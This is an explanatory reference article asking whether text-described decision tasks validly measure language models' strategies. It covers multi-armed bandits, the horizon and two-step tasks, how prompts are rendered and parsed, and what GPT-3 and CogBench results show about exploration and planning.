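# Do Text-Described Decision Tasks Measure How Language Models Decide?

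## What is a text-described decision task, and what would make it valid?

A text-described decision task is a test of decision-making given to a language model entirely in text. The experimenter describes a situation with two or more options, adds a record of the model's past choices and their outcomes, and asks for the next choice. Psychologists have long given people the same tasks on a screen, with buttons or pictured slot machines, to study how they learn from reward. Since 2022, researchers have given written versions to language models and inferred strategies such as exploration or planning from the answers. This inference is disputable because a model that receives only text can respond to the wording as well as to the rewards.

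### The bandit task

The best-known of these tasks is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown payoffs, and can learn about an arm only by trying it. *TextBandit* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a simple case with two arms, where one pays with 65% probability and the other with 30%. After each choice, the model receives a sentence stating whether it won. Below, A refers to the better arm and B to the worse one, and each win counts as one point.

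Suppose a player tries each of two arms once and then stays with whichever gave a point. Arm A gives a point 65% of the time and arm B 30% of the time. In about one game in ten (0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105), A gives nothing, B gives a point, and the player stays with B. The player then loses an average of 0.35 points per round (0.65 − 0.30), or 6.3 points over the remaining 18 rounds of a 20-round game. Giving the arm that looked worse one more try would have lost at most 0.35 points on average.

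A player exploits by choosing the arm that looks best so far, and explores by choosing another to learn about it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* illustrates this choice with a newcomer to a city who must decide whether to go back to a favourite restaurant or try an unknown one. The value of exploring depends on how many rounds are left, and is zero in the last round. Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, in which the player picks an arm because less is known about it, from random exploration, in which the player chooses less consistently and so sometimes tries an arm that looks worse.

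The usual score is regret, the reward that a player loses by not choosing the best arm:

Regret after T rounds = Σ (p_best − p_chosen), summed over rounds 1 to T

Here p_best is the chance that the best arm pays, and p_chosen is the chance that the chosen arm pays. A player who takes arm B in 6 of 20 rounds has a regret of 6 × 0.35 = 2.1 points. This is the difference between the 13 points expected from always taking arm A and the 10.9 expected from this player's choices. Each choice of arm B adds 0.35 to the regret and each choice of arm A adds nothing, whether or not the arm pays.

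Regret measures how well a player did but doesn't show how the player chose. A player who always takes the option named first learns nothing, but has zero regret if A comes first in the text and 7 points of regret, the worst possible, if B does.

### How a language model takes the test

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far (*Language models and psychological sciences*). A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. In a bandit task, where the answer may be a single letter, the model might assign a probability of 0.8 to "A" and 0.2 to "B". The sampling temperature controls how randomly the program picks. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the model would answer "A" on every run with that text.

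Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn the input text into probabilities, and they do not change during the test. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls language models "memory-less functions". After each round, the experimenter's program draws a payoff for the chosen arm and adds the result to the text, and the model processes the longer text from the beginning. If the program deleted this record, the model would receive the same input as in round one.

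The model must therefore learn about the arms from the text in front of it, which is called in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes models picking up new patterns from examples in a prompt without any update to their weights, and calls the mechanisms by which this happens "still largely unknown". The record serves as the model's memory of the game, but it is also a piece of prose that has an order, repeats some words more than others, and gives the arms names. Any of these features can shift the probability of the next token, which matters for the validity of the tests.

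### Where the practice came from, and what people want from it

The practice goes back to Binz and Schulz (2022), who tested OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They began with vignettes, short fixed stories taken from famous experiments. The results were hard to interpret because many of the vignettes were probably in GPT-3's training data, and small changes to the stories altered its answers drastically. Binz and Schulz then turned to tasks that a program writes out trial by trial, adding the model's response and the feedback each time. One was a two-armed bandit, on which GPT-3 had lower regret than people. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, write that this work "propelled the adoption" of psychological frameworks for testing language models.

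People want the results of these tasks for different reasons. Some only want to describe how a given model behaves when it does not know which option is best. Others want to predict how models will behave as agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) points out that agents increasingly work in settings that require a lot of exploration. For example, a firm that lets an agent choose suppliers would want to know whether it will settle on the first adequate one. A third group hopes to use models as stand-ins for human participants. Low regret alone does not make a model suitable for this purpose, because a good stand-in must also make the mistakes people make. These aims require different amounts of evidence, so a test could be good enough for the first and useless for the other two.

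### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For a property such as how exploratory a person is, there is no known true value to check a test score against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this situation. It describes a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes will show in test performance, and it says the evidence for a construct has to come from many sources. If a bandit score is supposed to reflect directed exploration, for example, it should rise when a player seeks out little-known arms, but not merely because the player likes the letter B. Many tests of language models lack such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct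 validity.

A valid task must first be reliable, because a score that changes from one measurement to the next cannot track anything stable. The simplest check is to run the same test twice. If a player takes the less familiar arm in 40% of games this week and 10% next week under the same conditions, neither figure is a good measure of the player. Bandit tasks are only moderately reliable even in people. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave three bandit tasks to 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. On a scale where 1 means that people kept their relative positions exactly, the estimates of directed exploration scored between 0.30 and 0.51. A cruder measure, how often people switched arms, was more reliable, at 0.56 to 0.69.

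A language model can pass the repeat test without having a stable disposition. At a temperature of zero, it should give the same answer to the same text, so near-perfect agreement between two runs follows from the setting. A more demanding check is parallel-forms reliability, which Lin (2027) lists in *From Prompts to Constructs*. It requires the score to stay similar when the experimenter rewords the task without changing its meaning.

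Convergent validity requires that different tests of the same property agree. A model that explores more than other models in a two-armed bandit should also explore more in a four-armed one. Discriminant validity requires that a test's scores not closely track scores for other properties. If models' exploration scores correlated strongly with how well they counted wins in a long list, the bandit might be measuring counting. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted on both and observed that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test it was meant to differ from.

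Human data show that neither can be assumed. Witte and colleagues found that directed exploration in one bandit task correlated with directed exploration in the other two at 0.12 and 0.17, while the measures from those two tasks correlated with each other at 0.39. After the researchers simplified the statistical models and pooled the three tasks, the tendency to follow estimated rewards correlated at 0.37 with working memory, which was supposed to be a separate ability. Some of the doubt about what a psychologist's task measures therefore also applies to a text version of it.

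A finding has external validity if it also holds with other wordings, models and tasks and, ultimately, in real decisions. If a finding about exploration generalises, a model that samples unfamiliar buttons in a game should also consult an unfamiliar source when it searches for information on someone's behalf. In people, Witte and colleagues found no significant correlation between their pooled exploration measures and participants' reports of their own tendency to explore. A link between exploring in tasks and exploring elsewhere therefore cannot be assumed, although this result does not rule one out, because questionnaires also have weaknesses.

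### Decision strategy and surface pattern

The literature has no agreed definition of what counts as a strategy in a model's choices, so this reference uses its own working definitions. A decision strategy is a stable rule that maps reward history to choices, holds when irrelevant text changes, and predicts choices in new conditions. A surface pattern is a regularity in choices driven by text features that carry no information about reward, such as option order or repeated words.

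Neither definition depends on how good the choices are or how closely they resemble people's. "Stay with an arm until it fails, then switch" is a decision strategy, though far from the best one. "Take the option named first" is a surface pattern, even in games where it earns the maximum. A model may also mix the two, for instance by following the rewards but favouring one letter whenever the arms seem about equally good. Three tests follow from the definitions.

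The first requirement for validity is that irrelevant text should not affect the model's choices. Suppose arm A has given a reward in three of five tries and arm B in one of two, and the model chooses A. If the names are swapped throughout the history, the model should choose B, which now has A's record. It is harder to decide which text is irrelevant. Austin and colleagues studied arms whose names suggest something about reward, and a player who expects more from a promising name is not obviously making an error. The clearest cases are changes that no sensible player could treat as information, such as exchanging two arbitrary letters.

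Invariance is not enough, because a model that answers at random passes that test perfectly. The second test is whether the model's choices respond to relevant quantities, such as how often each arm has won, how often the player has tried it and how many rounds remain. The choices should also change in the right direction. Adding wins to arm B's record should make the model more likely to choose B, and a model that explores in order to learn should explore less as the game nears its end.

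The third and hardest test is predicting choices in new conditions. The experimenter works out a rule from one set of games, say those with payoffs of 65% and 30%, and uses it to predict choices in games with three arms or closer payoffs. A good design picks conditions in which rival rules predict different choices. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) did this with a relative of the bandit task, in which players press buttons to find out which of four is biased towards red. On each round the experimenters blocked up to three buttons. When every button is open, a player who follows the evidence and one who just repeats the last choice can press the same button. Once that button is blocked, the player who follows the evidence should move to the next most probable one, but repeating the last choice is no longer possible.

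### Three views of the results

One view is that the tests reveal strategies. In the 2023 PNAS version of their study, Binz and Schulz proposed to treat GPT-3 "as a participant in a psychological experiment" because psychologists had designed these tasks to separate different ways of solving the same problem, which a score for correct answers cannot do. They also argued that the particular problems could not have appeared in the model's training data, because a program generates each game afresh.

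Sceptics reply that an apparent strategy may be a surface pattern. Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. Even a new game can consist of familiar phrases, and the model may be responding to those. Binz and Schulz mentioned Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching it. They also conceded that GPT-3's behaviour might change if someone modified the program that generated the tasks.

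A more modest view is that each result describes one pairing of model and prompt. Campbell and Fiske held that every test is a "trait-method unit", so a score always reflects the measuring procedure as well as the trait. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that stated only a broad goal with prompts that explicitly told the model to explore. Under the broad goal, models often committed early to a worse arm. It is hard to say which of the two prompts shows how the model "really" decides. But a result that holds for only one prompt is of little use to anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour under another.

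The three views lead to different predictions. If the tests reveal strategies, a rule inferred from a model's choices under one wording should also predict its choices under another. If they reveal surface patterns, choices should follow the order and names of the arms even when the rewards favor a different choice. If each result is specific to a pairing of model and prompt, the rule should predict choices in new games well under the original prompt and badly under a different one.

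## How is a bandit task turned into a prompt?

To tell these views apart, one has to know exactly what text the model receives and how a program turns its reply into a choice. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, used a task short enough to follow in full. They cast the model as a space explorer who visits one of two planets in each round and finds either gold coins or nothing. Here is an original prompt of the same kind, at the point where the model has made three trips and must choose the fourth:

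```
You are a trader with one ship. On each trip you fly to Planet X or
Planet Y and return with 100 crystals or an empty hold. Each planet has
its own fixed chance of crystals, which you do not know. You will make
20 trips. Collect as many crystals as you can.
```

Trip 1: Planet X, empty hold
Trip 2: Planet Y, 100 crystals
Trip 3: Planet Y, empty hold

Where do you fly on trip 4? Answer with one letter, X or Y.
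Planet
```

The prompt contains a cover story, two labels (X and Y), a goal, a horizon of 20 trips, a raw history, a question and an answer format. Its last word begins an answer for the model to complete.

### One choice through the loop

Suppose the experimenter has set planet X to pay on 25% of trips and planet Y on 75%. These figures stay in the program and never appear in the text. Trip 4 then runs as follows:

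1. The program sends the text to the model, which assigns a probability of about 0.7 to "Y" and 0.3 to "X".
2. The sampling software picks one token, in this case "Y".
3. A parser, the piece of code that converts replies into choices, matches "Y" to planet Y.
4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. It gets 0.41, which is below 0.75, so the trip pays.
5. The program adds "Trip 4: Planet Y, 100 crystals" to the history, changes the question to trip 5 and sends the longer text.

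At the end, the program has a list of choices and rewards much like the data file from a human experiment. For each model and condition, Wang and colleagues ran 200 games of 100 rounds, or 20,000 queries.

### The story, the labels and the goal

A cover story gives the choices a setting, but it can also prompt the model to use knowledge from outside the game. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, described the same bandit in one prompt as a room with coloured buttons and in another as a website that picks advertisements. They thought the advertising story might help, because recommendation systems often use bandit algorithms. Austin and colleagues told the model in one of their three cover stories that it faced a "3-armed bandit problem". A model that recognises the textbook problem may give a textbook answer, so this wording could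 test something different from a story about fields.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) opened their prompt in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* with "You are a real human agent". They compared the models with people, so any similarity they found may be partly due to that instruction.

Because a model may favour one letter, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* assigned letters to the options at random at the start of each run and shuffled the order of the options on every trial. Wang and colleagues kept the labels X and Y, named X first, and made X the better planet whenever the planets differed. In those games, a model would choose X whether it preferred the letter X, the first option or the higher reward.

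Shuffling the order of the options also changes how a position bias looks in the data. If the order is fixed, a model that always picks the option named first will pick the same arm every time, which looks like perseveration. If the order is shuffled on each trial, the same model will switch between arms at random, which looks like random exploration. To detect the bias, the experimenter has to record the order used on each trial and check the choices against it.

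The usual goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but some prompts add advice. One version of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' advertising prompt states that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven psychology experiments for language models, includes a reminder in one bandit task that the best results require exploring both machines. That task is used to measure how well a model judges its own confidence, so the advice may do little harm there, but in a test of exploration it would prompt the behaviour being studied.

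A player also needs to know the horizon, the total number of rounds, to judge how much exploring is worth. Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Austin and colleagues both give the model this number. The planet prompt gives the current trial number but not the total of 100, so the model cannot know when exploring stops being worthwhile. In preliminary tests for *Exploration with Foundation Models*, adding the maximum number of trials did not improve performance. It could still have changed when the models explored, since different sequences of choices can earn the same total reward.

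### The record of past rounds

The trader prompt uses a raw history, with one line per visit. A summarised history would replace its three lines with two: one visit to planet X with no success, and two visits to planet Y with one success. Over 100 rounds, a program that resends the history every round would send 4,950 lines in total with the raw format and about 200 with the summary. Providers charge by the token, so the choice of format affects how many games a researcher can afford.

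When each arm's chance of reward is fixed, a summary of counts and averages contains everything in the history that helps to identify the better arm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues included this summary in case the model made arithmetic errors or did not realise that it should add up the results. Austin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, one of the models they tested, did better overall with a summary.

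But a summary leaves out the order of events. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss needs to know the last outcome, which the summary does not show. A model also cannot deliberately repeat its last choice if the text does not identify it. The summary thus rules out some strategies as well as some surface patterns. If payoffs drift over time, as in a four-armed task that Zhang and colleagues used, a plain average also discards useful information, because recent rewards are a better guide to current payoffs than old ones.

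The program can put the record into a single message that it rebuilds each round, as *TextBandit* did, or it can hold a conversation in which each earlier answer stays in the text as the model's own turn. With a rebuilt message, the experimenter controls the history and can start every game from the same invented outcomes. A conversation preserves whatever the model wrote when it made each choice, but it also gives the model more of its own phrasing to copy. Zhang and colleagues invited some models to think out loud, but the record they passed on held only the round number, the choice and the reward. If a model had written that it would try machine 2 twice more before deciding, the next prompt would not have contained that plan.

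### The form of the answer

Wang and colleagues cut off each reply after one token, which makes parsing easy and keeps the model from reasoning in writing before it chooses. But the limit can also cut off the choice itself. A chat model normally starts a new reply instead of continuing the user's sentence, and if that reply starts with "Planet", it ends before the letter.

Free text avoids this problem but makes the choice harder for a program to extract. Zhang and colleagues print several sample replies. One ends by choosing "Arm 1", although the prompt called the options machines. Another ends with a decision to "try it again", where "it" refers to a machine named earlier in the sentence. When Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed up to 300 tokens for reasoning, some models exceeded the requested word limit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked models to put their final choice between two tags,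 which a program can find in a reply of any length.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* asked models to choose among baskets of prizes with partly hidden values, laid out as a table. The models acted through function calls, which are commands issued in a fixed form. The researchers first tried several table formats and kept the one that gave the most reliable behaviour. That was sensible, but it means the results describe how models behave with a format chosen to suit them.

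Sampling temperature affects the choice whenever the model gives more than one answer some probability. In the trader example, the model never answers X at a temperature of 0, but it answers X 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 40% of the time at a temperature of 2. These choices of X look like random exploration, although they come from a software setting. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0 to isolate what they call "deliberate" exploration. In some prompts they instead asked the model to state a probability for each option, and the program drew the choice from those probabilities.

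Wang and colleagues also varied top-p, a setting that keeps only the most probable tokens, as few as needed for their probabilities to add up to at least p. If X and Y are the only plausible answers, a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the more probable one. Their condition with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.5 should therefore give nearly the same choices as their condition with a temperature of 0, so their four conditions effectively test three settings.

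### Answers that name no option

Sometimes the model's reply matches neither option, such as "Both". The program can ask again, drop the trial, pick an arm at random or count the reply as a failure. Wang and colleagues coded invalid answers as unrewarded choices and kept them in the analysis, so a formatting error lowers the score just as a bad decision does. Asking again avoids this, but at a temperature of 0 the same prompt should produce the same invalid answer. If the program records an invalid answer in the history as a visit to planet X that found nothing, the model receives false evidence about planet X.

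High temperatures make invalid answers more common. In the example above, a stray token's probability would rise from 0.01% at a temperature of 1 to about 0.7% at a temperature of 2, and a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens.

In the planet task, when X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, Gemini-2.5 collected about 74 rewards per 100 trials at a temperature of 0 but only 50 at a temperature of 2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid outputs, at a rate of around 2%. But two invalid answers in 100 trials can directly remove at most two rewards, so most of the drop must have another cause. Much of it is explained by Gemini-2.5 choosing the better planet in only 65% of trials at the higher temperature. A player with that rate should still collect about 57 rewards, seven more than Gemini-2.5 did, and a 2% rate of invalid answers is too low to explain that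 gap either.

### Many texts for one task

Austin and colleagues describe the procedure with three functions. A rendering function ρ turns the task into text, the model's policy π turns the text into a reply, and a parser φ turns the reply into an action. With the history and labels written out, round t looks like this:

text = ρ(h, L, c)

reply ~ π(text)

action = φ(reply)

Here h is the history of choices and rewards up to round t, L is the set of labels and c is the cover story. The sign "~" means that the reply may involve chance. The probability that the model takes arm a is the total probability of all replies that the parser converts into a:

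P(a | h, L, c) = Σ π(reply | ρ(h, L, c)), summed over replies with φ(reply) = a

A classical bandit algorithm uses only the numbers. Its formula contains no L or c, so it makes the same choices whether the arms are described as planets or fields. A language model always receives some labels and some wording, so the measured probability depends on the model, the rendering and the parser together. The invariance test checks whether P stays the same under irrelevant changes to L or c. The formal parser assigns an action to every possible reply, but real replies sometimes fit no action, so an experimenter also needs a rule for invalid answers.

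The same bandit task can be written as many different prompts. An experimenter can assign two different letters to two arms in 650 ways (26 × 25) and can name either arm first, which gives 1,300 versions of the trader prompt with the same story. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combined five two-way choices (cover story, framing, history format, type of answer and written reasoning) into 32 prompt designs for the same bandit. Some of these designs do more than reword the task, because they add advice to explore. All 32 have the same arms, payoffs and number of rounds, and a study that uses one prompt samples only one of them.

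### How people and models take the test

Researchers who compare models with people usually try to give both the same instructions. Guiomar and colleagues did so, but their human participants played a graphical version in a one-hour live competition. *Playing repeated games with large language models* gave people the same cover story and history as the models, but in more concise text and with visual cues. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) turned a gamble that people had seen as a pie chart into a text prompt.

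Tasks with the same rules can still differ a lot, as the four-armed task in Zhang and colleagues' study shows. The human data came from the placebo condition of an earlier drug study.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Four coloured squares on a screen | Machines numbered 0 to 3 in text |
| Past rewards | Points shown after each choice; players keep track themselves | Complete list in every prompt |
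| Payment | €270, plus a bonus of €30–50 that depended on points | None |
| Answer | One of the four squares | Text from which a program extracts a number |
| Rounds | 300, in four blocks of 75 | 300, each a separate query |
| Sample | 31 people | 15 runs per model and setting |

Zhang and colleagues argue that screenshots would add errors of perception, while text gives the model the same information as people in the format it handles best. The point about screenshots is reasonable, but the information is not quite the same. In round 200, a person has only a memory of the earlier rewards, while the model receives all 199 of them. The same choice can therefore have different causes. A person may return to a neglected square because they have forgotten its rewards, whereas a model has those rewards in its prompt, although it may use a long list badly.

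People and models also differ in how much practice and time they get. In Guiomar and colleagues' study, 46 people each played 100 games and could use what they learned in earlier games in later ones, which a model cannot do if each game starts with a fresh prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues cut one bandit task from 400 trials for people to about 80 for models, because some models at the time could not process a longer text. For a model, the closest equivalent of time pressure is a limit on reasoning, such as the 150 tokens that Austin and colleagues allowed two of their models before each choice.

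The samples are not comparable either. Thirty-one people differ in their habits and abilities, whereas fifteen runs of one model with the same prompt differ only in the rewards drawn and the tokens sampled. More runs give a more precise estimate for that model and prompt, but the margin of error does not account for differences between models or prompts.

### Giving people the text version

One way to deal with these differences is to give people the test in the form that the model receives. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) raise this idea in *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of Centaur, a language model further trained on human choices. That training used data from about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all transcribed into text. The people took only the original experiments, not the text versions. Orr and colleagues argue that if Centaur simulates how people do these tasks, people should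 behave similarly on both versions. They acknowledge that they have no data to settle the question.

Their example is a go/no-go task, in which people must quickly press a button when they see one colour and do nothing when they see another. In the transcript, a trial is a line of text recording that the participant saw "colour2" and pressed X in 381 milliseconds. Reading that line doesn't require seeing a colour or holding back a movement, so the two versions probably draw on different abilities. Transcribing a bandit task loses less, because which option a person chooses matters more than how quickly they choose it.

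The argument is weaker against Centaur than the example suggests. Centaur is meant to predict what people do in the original experiments, and the transcript is a way of encoding those experiments. Its predictions could therefore be right even if people behaved quite differently when given the transcript. The argument is stronger against studies that treat a language model as a participant and compare its score with people's scores. In those studies, the model takes the text version and people take the graphical one, so the difference in format could produce the difference in scores.

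Orr and colleagues imagine people reading roughly 135,000 recorded trials before the test, to match Centaur's training. People would not need this preparation for an ordinary bandit prompt, because the model receives only the record of its own game. A person could read the trader prompt, type a letter and receive the text again with one more line. A study could compare people playing on a screen, people playing from the text and models playing from the text. If people explored less with a full written record than on a screen, the record might also explain part of the gap between people and models in existing studies. Equal scores for people and models on the same text would rule out the format as an explanation, but people and models could still be following different rules.

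## What can a pattern of choices reveal about strategy?

To tell decision strategies apart, psychologists design tasks in which different strategies lead to different choices, even if they earn about the same reward. The best designs compare a player's choices in two situations that differ in only one respect, as the horizon task and the two-step task do. A habit unrelated to that difference, such as a preference for the letter F, should affect both situations about equally and largely cancel out in the comparison. This is the strongest argument for inferring a language model's strategy from its choices.

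### The horizon task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced the horizon task in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Players complete many short games, each with two slot machines, here called F and J. Each machine's payoffs vary around a fixed average that the player does not know. In the first four rounds, the experimenter dictates which machine to play. These forced choices show the player either two payoffs from each machine (equal information) or one payoff from one machine and three from the other (unequal information). The player then makes either one free choice or six. The analysis focuses on the first free choice, because until then the one-choice and six-choice games differ only in how many choices remain.

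Suppose F has paid 50 points in its only round, while J has paid 49, 52 and 55, an average of 52. The payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*. A player with no prior expectations about the machines should put the chance that F is better at about 41%. With one choice left, the player should take J, because exploring has no value. With six choices left, taking J every time would earn 312 points on average, while trying F once and then staying with whichever machine has the higher average would earn about 317.

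Researchers separate the two kinds of exploration with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a choice, log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of choosing F = b₀ + b₁D + b₂H + b₃(D × H)

D is F's average payoff so far minus J's, and H is 0 in games with one free choice and 1 in games with six. In the unequal condition, F stands for the machine the player has seen less, so b₂ measures directed exploration, which is how much more the player favors the less familiar machine when more choices remain. If b₁ is 0.2, b₂ is 0.8 and the other two coefficients are zero, a player chooses F when its average is two points below J's 40% of the time with one choice left and 60% of the time with six.

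In the equal condition, neither machine is more familiar, so a preference for the unfamiliar cannot explain the choice. A player who explores at random gives less weight to the difference in payoffs when more choices remain, which makes b₃ negative. If the weight on each point of difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of choosing a machine that looks ten points worse rises from 12% to 27%.

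The games with one free choice serve as a baseline. Some people like or dislike the unknown, or choose erratically, no matter how many choices remain, and *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the baseline controls for these tendencies. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 people and found that they sought more information and chose more noisily when six choices remained than when only one did.

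### The two-step task

The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues published in 2011, tests whether a player plans. In the text version that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3, the player boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time (a common trip) and the other planet 30% of the time (a rare trip). The player then trades with one of two aliens on that planet and receives treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

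A "model-free" learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever choice came before a reward. A "model-based" learner, or planner, chooses using its knowledge of how the task works, in this case where each ship usually goes. "Model" here refers to that knowledge, not to a language model.

Suppose the player boards the ship to X, lands on Y by a rare trip and finds treasure. Both learners start with every value at 0.5 and move a value halfway towards each outcome, where treasure counts as 1. The model-free learner raises the value of the ship to X to 0.75 and boards it again. The planner instead raises the value of planet Y to 0.75 and works out what each ship is worth:

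Ship to X = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Ship to Y = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.675

The planner therefore switches to the ship to Y. The two learners disagree only after rare trips:

| Last trip | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common, treasure | Stay | Stay |
| Rare, treasure | Stay | Switch |
| Common, junk | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, junk | Switch | Stay |

Real players show these patterns only as tendencies, so researchers compare how often a player stays after each kind of trip. They measure planning by the interaction between reward and trip type, which is how much more a reward increases staying after a common trip than after a rare one. People show a mixture of both patterns.

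### What GPT-3 did

Binz and Schulz ran both tasks on GPT-3 at a sampling temperature of 0. In the horizon task, GPT-3's mean regret was 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. GPT-3 and people did equally well in games with one free choice. In games with six free choices, GPT-3 started ahead, but people improved more and caught up by the end. We would expect this pattern if people gave up some early reward to learn about the machines.

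The regressions are consistent with that reading. GPT-3 favoured the machine that had paid more, but the number of remaining choices had no detectable effect on its behaviour. The estimate of directed exploration was −0.15 (standard error 0.27), which rules out an effect as large as the 0.8 in the example above, but not a small one. At the upper end of the 95% interval (0.38), a 40% chance of choosing the less familiar machine would rise to about 49%.

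GPT-3 also strongly preferred the machine with more recorded payoffs, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz suspected that this preference came partly from its training to predict text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

They also concluded that GPT-3 showed a rudimentary form of random exploration, because its choices depended on the difference in payoffs. That evidence is weak, since a player who always takes the better-paying machine would show the same dependence. And because the temperature was 0, any apparent noise in GPT-3's choices must come from differences between prompts, such as particular numbers or their order. Luo and colleagues used neural networks to look for similar hidden regularities in people's choices. The networks fitted the choices better than the standard regression, but they still predicted only 73% of choices when six remained,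 compared with 81% when one remained. Luo and colleagues concluded that much of the extra noise in people really is random. The same regression coefficient can therefore reflect chance in a person and an unexamined effect of the prompt in a language model.

GPT-3 did better on the two-step task. Over 200 games of 20 trips each, it was less likely to choose the same ship again after a rare trip that led to treasure, and more likely to do so after a rare trip that led to junk. Both tendencies match the planner's column in the table. Binz and Schulz took them as signs of deliberate planning, but noted a conflict with another of their tests, in which GPT-3 gave the quick wrong answer to all three short puzzles designed to tempt people into it. However, these puzzles were among the famous vignettes that may have been in GPT-3's training data.

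### CogBench and the gap between score and strategy

Coda-Forno and colleagues extended this approach to 35 language models in CogBench. From its seven experiments they derived ten measures of behaviour:

| Experiment | What the measures describe |
|---|---|
| Judging which urn a ball came from | Weight given to prior odds; weight given to new evidence |
| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration |
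| Bandit task with changing payoffs | How well confidence matches accuracy |
| Learning about several pairs of machines | Learning rate; extra learning from good news |
| Two-step task | Planning |
| Money now or later | Preference for earlier payment |
| Inflating a balloon that may burst | Risk-taking |

They kept these measures separate from the score in each task and scaled both so that 0 stood for a random player and 1 for the average person. The separation mattered most in the horizon task. Six of the seven best-known models scored higher than people, yet most explored less. The exception was the chat version of LLaMA-2-70, which showed more random exploration than people.

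A model that compares averages accurately should score well even if it explores little, because the forced choices already provide most of the information it needs. In *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, the two machines' true averages differed by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. If these gaps are equally common, a player who never explores and always takes the machine with the higher observed average after the forced choices will pick the better machine on the first free choice in about 89% of games with equal information and 87% of games with unequal information.

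*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) found a similar gap in eight newer models, most of them built to return a decision in a single step. The best, Nox, chose the better machine 86% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a simple learning model fitted to people's choices. But having more choices ahead affected all eight models less than it affected people. These results do not establish how models behave when they reason in writing before each choice.

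The balloon task is an even clearer example. A player who never inflates the balloon earns nothing, as does one who inflates it until it bursts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version scored the same on this task but had opposite attitudes to risk.

In the two-step task, a player's score is almost no evidence of whether the player plans. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free learner and a planner, each with settings that maximised its rewards. The model-free learner earned a reward on 55.8% of trips and the planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for a player who chose entirely at random. A player who picked the ship at random but learned which alien to trade with did not do significantly worse than either learner. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning earned no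 extra reward in this task. The eight models that Hou tested earned rewards on between 49% and 55% of trips, and a score at the top of that range could come from either a planner or a model-free learner.

Coda-Forno and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a good score in the two-step task can indicate planning, because the proprietary models that could do the task showed at least as much of the planning pattern as people did. Larger models also showed more of it. But they designed the task so that both strategies would earn equal rewards, so planning cannot have produced the higher scores. A more likely explanation is that more capable models are better at choosing aliens and, separately, more likely to show the planning pattern.

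### Imitating the planner

If scores cannot identify a strategy, researchers have to infer it from the pattern of choices. They can do so only if no other plausible rule produces the same pattern. Akam and colleagues found several rules that produce the planner's pattern without any planning.

This analysis can make a model-free learner look like a planner. A model-free learner that already favours the better ship is likely to board it again whatever happens on the next trip. That ship also brings more common trips with treasure and more rare trips with junk, the two outcomes after which a planner stays. Averaged over many trips, the learner therefore seems to respond to the combination of trip type and reward, although it ignores trip type. This effect was strong in a simplified task with larger differences in reward but very small in the original version. It is probably a minor concern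 for the GPT-3 and CogBench tests, which used the original probabilities for the ships and a similar range of rewards.

A more serious rival is what Akam and colleagues call a "reward-as-cue" strategy. In the spaceship version it has four lines:

- treasure on X: board the ship to X;
- treasure on Y: board the ship to Y;
- junk on X: board the ship to Y;
- junk on Y: board the ship to X.

When the ship that usually goes to X lands on Y instead and the player finds treasure there, this rule next picks the ship that usually goes to Y, as the planner does. It also matches the planner's column in the other three cases. But a player can follow the rule without a map and without working out what either ship is worth, because it is a fixed habit that links the last outcome to the next choice.

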